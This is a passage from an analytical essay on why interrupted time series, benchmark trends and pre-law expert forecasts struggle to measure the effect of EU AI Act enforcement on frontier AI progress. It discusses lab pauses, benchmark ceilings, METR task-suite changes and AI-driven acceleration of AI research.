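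The actual scores rose above the trend instead. The line through the 13 records up to June reaches about 168 points in mid-November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then. Epoch AI changed its statistical method that autumn, but the effect was too small to explain the difference. An interrupted time series with August as its treatment date would, taken literally, imply that the pauses put the frontier five months ahead of schedule. The pauses can't have done that, so something else must have sped up progress by more than the pauses slowed it.

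EU enforcement began in the same month, so the pauses would start almost at the beginning of the "after" period in a study of it. The pauses belong in the counterfactual if the security incidents would have caused them without the law, but if the prospect of fines made a lab pause earlier or for longer, part of the delay is an effect of the law. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from capability scores, but they might be able to from internal records of why each lab paused.

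### When the tests run out

Progress on a benchmark can appear to slow simply because models are approaching the maximum score. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every six months, and its chance of solving a typical question follows the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. Its scores might be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, a gain of 38 points in the first year and 10 in the second. If a law took effect at the end of the first year, a researcher using the raw scores would conclude that progress had then slowed by almost three-quarters, even though the model's ability grew at a constant rate.

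The ECI is less affected because it combines easy and difficult tests, with at least four scores for each model according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. But fewer tests are informative near the top of the scale. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, released in December 2024, 4.2 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, released a year later, and 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5. If this continues, models released after a law will have noisier scores than those released before it, and the detection limits calculated above will be too optimistic.

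METR's measure has a harder ceiling. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The latest models succeed at nearly all the tasks, so the suite may not capture longer horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR's researchers sometimes measure a model late or skip it, which leaves gaps in an already short series.

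Another suite gives only a rough estimate for a model with a nearly perfect score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post, measures what OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum, so the estimate of its horizon runs from 8 minutes to an hour. A forecaster using the low end would see moderate progress, while one using the high end would see almost three more doublings.

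Harder tests solve this problem, but switching to them changes what the series measures. METR published new results in November 2026, three and a half months after EU enforcement began, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a researcher joins the old series to the new one, the change of tasks falls in the period after the law.

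When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look 26% faster. That difference is about as large as the smallest slowdown a one-year study could detect. The best protection is to run the old and new tasks on the same models and use the overlap to link the two sets of results. This gets harder with time because developers withdraw old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available.

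The new tasks also show that a single trend can miss part of what a law might affect. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most of the tests behind the ECI and the time horizon are of that kind. A regulation that slowed improvement in models' judgement would therefore hardly change either measure.

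Switching to a more realistic measure when enforcement begins would be worse, though, because the real-work horizons that Naam describes have grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If a researcher used METR's data before August 2026 and OpenAI's internal data afterwards, the AI Act's enforcement would appear to have caused a sharp slowdown. But real work may have lagged behind the benchmarks all along, with the gap missing from earlier data only because OpenAI hadn't published comparable figures.

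### AI that speeds up AI research

The most likely reason the frontier rose above its trend in late 2026 is that AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation that thezvi describes, is the best evidence on this so far. METR's researchers had access to data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

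METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR reasonably gave these guesses little weight, since people put little effort into their answers and one person's time savings don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

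An acceleration of this size could hide the effect of a law. Suppose that without regulation the whole frontier would have sped up from 14 points a year to 26.6, in line with the 1.9 estimate, and that a law slows it by 20%, to 21.3 points a year. An analyst using an interrupted time series would conclude that the law had raised the speed of progress by 52%, when it had actually lowered it by more than 5 points a year.

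Nobody knows AI's contribution to progress accurately enough to correct the counterfactual for it. At the lower end of the confidence interval for that contribution, the frontier would have gained 21 points a year without the law, and at the upper end 39. An observed gain of 21.3 would mean the law had no effect in the first case and cut progress by almost half in the second.

Some of the acceleration may also have other causes. Thezvi quotes METR's view that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Infobae also reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, the baseline was too slow, and part of the speed-up was a return to normal. The index also covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement.

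Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but researchers outside the lab still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

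METR did this work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, a period that overlaps with the voluntary pauses. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. METR still found that the acceleration continued in October. This suggests that either a pause of a few weeks in some kinds of training did little to offset the acceleration, or METR would have found a larger one without the pause.

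Acceleration also changes how a delay appears on the graph. If the frontier stops for two weeks and then resumes the same path, the gap in points depends on the current rate of progress. The gap is 0.5 points at 14 points a year and 1.1 points at 28 points a year. A researcher who fits straight lines in an interrupted time series could mistake this growing gap for a lower slope, even though the delay is still two weeks. The delay may also shrink if a lab uses the time to prepare better experiments, or grow if the pause postpones a tool that the lab needs to build the next model.

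### Forecasts recorded before a law

Instead of extending a line, a researcher could use predictions that people wrote down before a law took effect. Forecasters can take into account things that a trend can't, such as a data centre under construction or a new training method. They also can't adjust their predictions to fit the result. The estimated effect would be

effect = observed outcome − forecast made before the law

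Comparing actual progress with expert forecasts works only if the forecasts are accurate on average. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Suppose experts predict a gain of 9 points for the coming year, and the frontier gains 12 with the law but would have gained 14 without it. Compared with the forecast, the law appears to have added 3 points, when it actually reduced the gain by 2.

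People who work with the measurements make the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making predictions for 2026 when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Past growth implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher considered the software forecasts much too conservative. Predictions about what models can do without written reasoning have also been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier median forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

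A researcher could correct for such errors using the forecasters' past record. If a panel predicted 10 points a year in a period when the frontier gained 14, the researcher might raise its next forecast by 40%. A new forecast of 11 points would become 15.4, and an observed gain of 14 would suggest that the law slowed progress by 1.4 points a year. But forecasters learn from their mistakes. If the panel has already raised its estimates and now needs a correction of only 20%, the corrected forecast is 13.2 points, and the law appears to have sped up progress by 0.8 points a year.

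Forecasters may also have the law in mind when they answer. Someone who made a forecast in 2023 of AI progress in Europe or worldwide knew that the AI Act was coming and might already have lowered the estimate because of it. Comparing that forecast with actual progress would then understate the law's effect, just as anticipation biases a before-and-after study. To avoid this, researchers can ask for two forecasts before lawmakers decide, one assuming the law passes and one assuming it fails. A general tendency to underestimate progress affects both forecasts and largely cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

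That difference measures what the experts expect the law to do. Testing whether they are right requires comparing the outcome with the forecast for the world without the law, and the underestimation does not cancel out in that comparison. Paired forecasts are still worth collecting because they take little effort and record what informed people believed before anyone knew the result. For a law whose effects may take years to reach a released model, they may also be the only estimate available when lawmakers have to vote.
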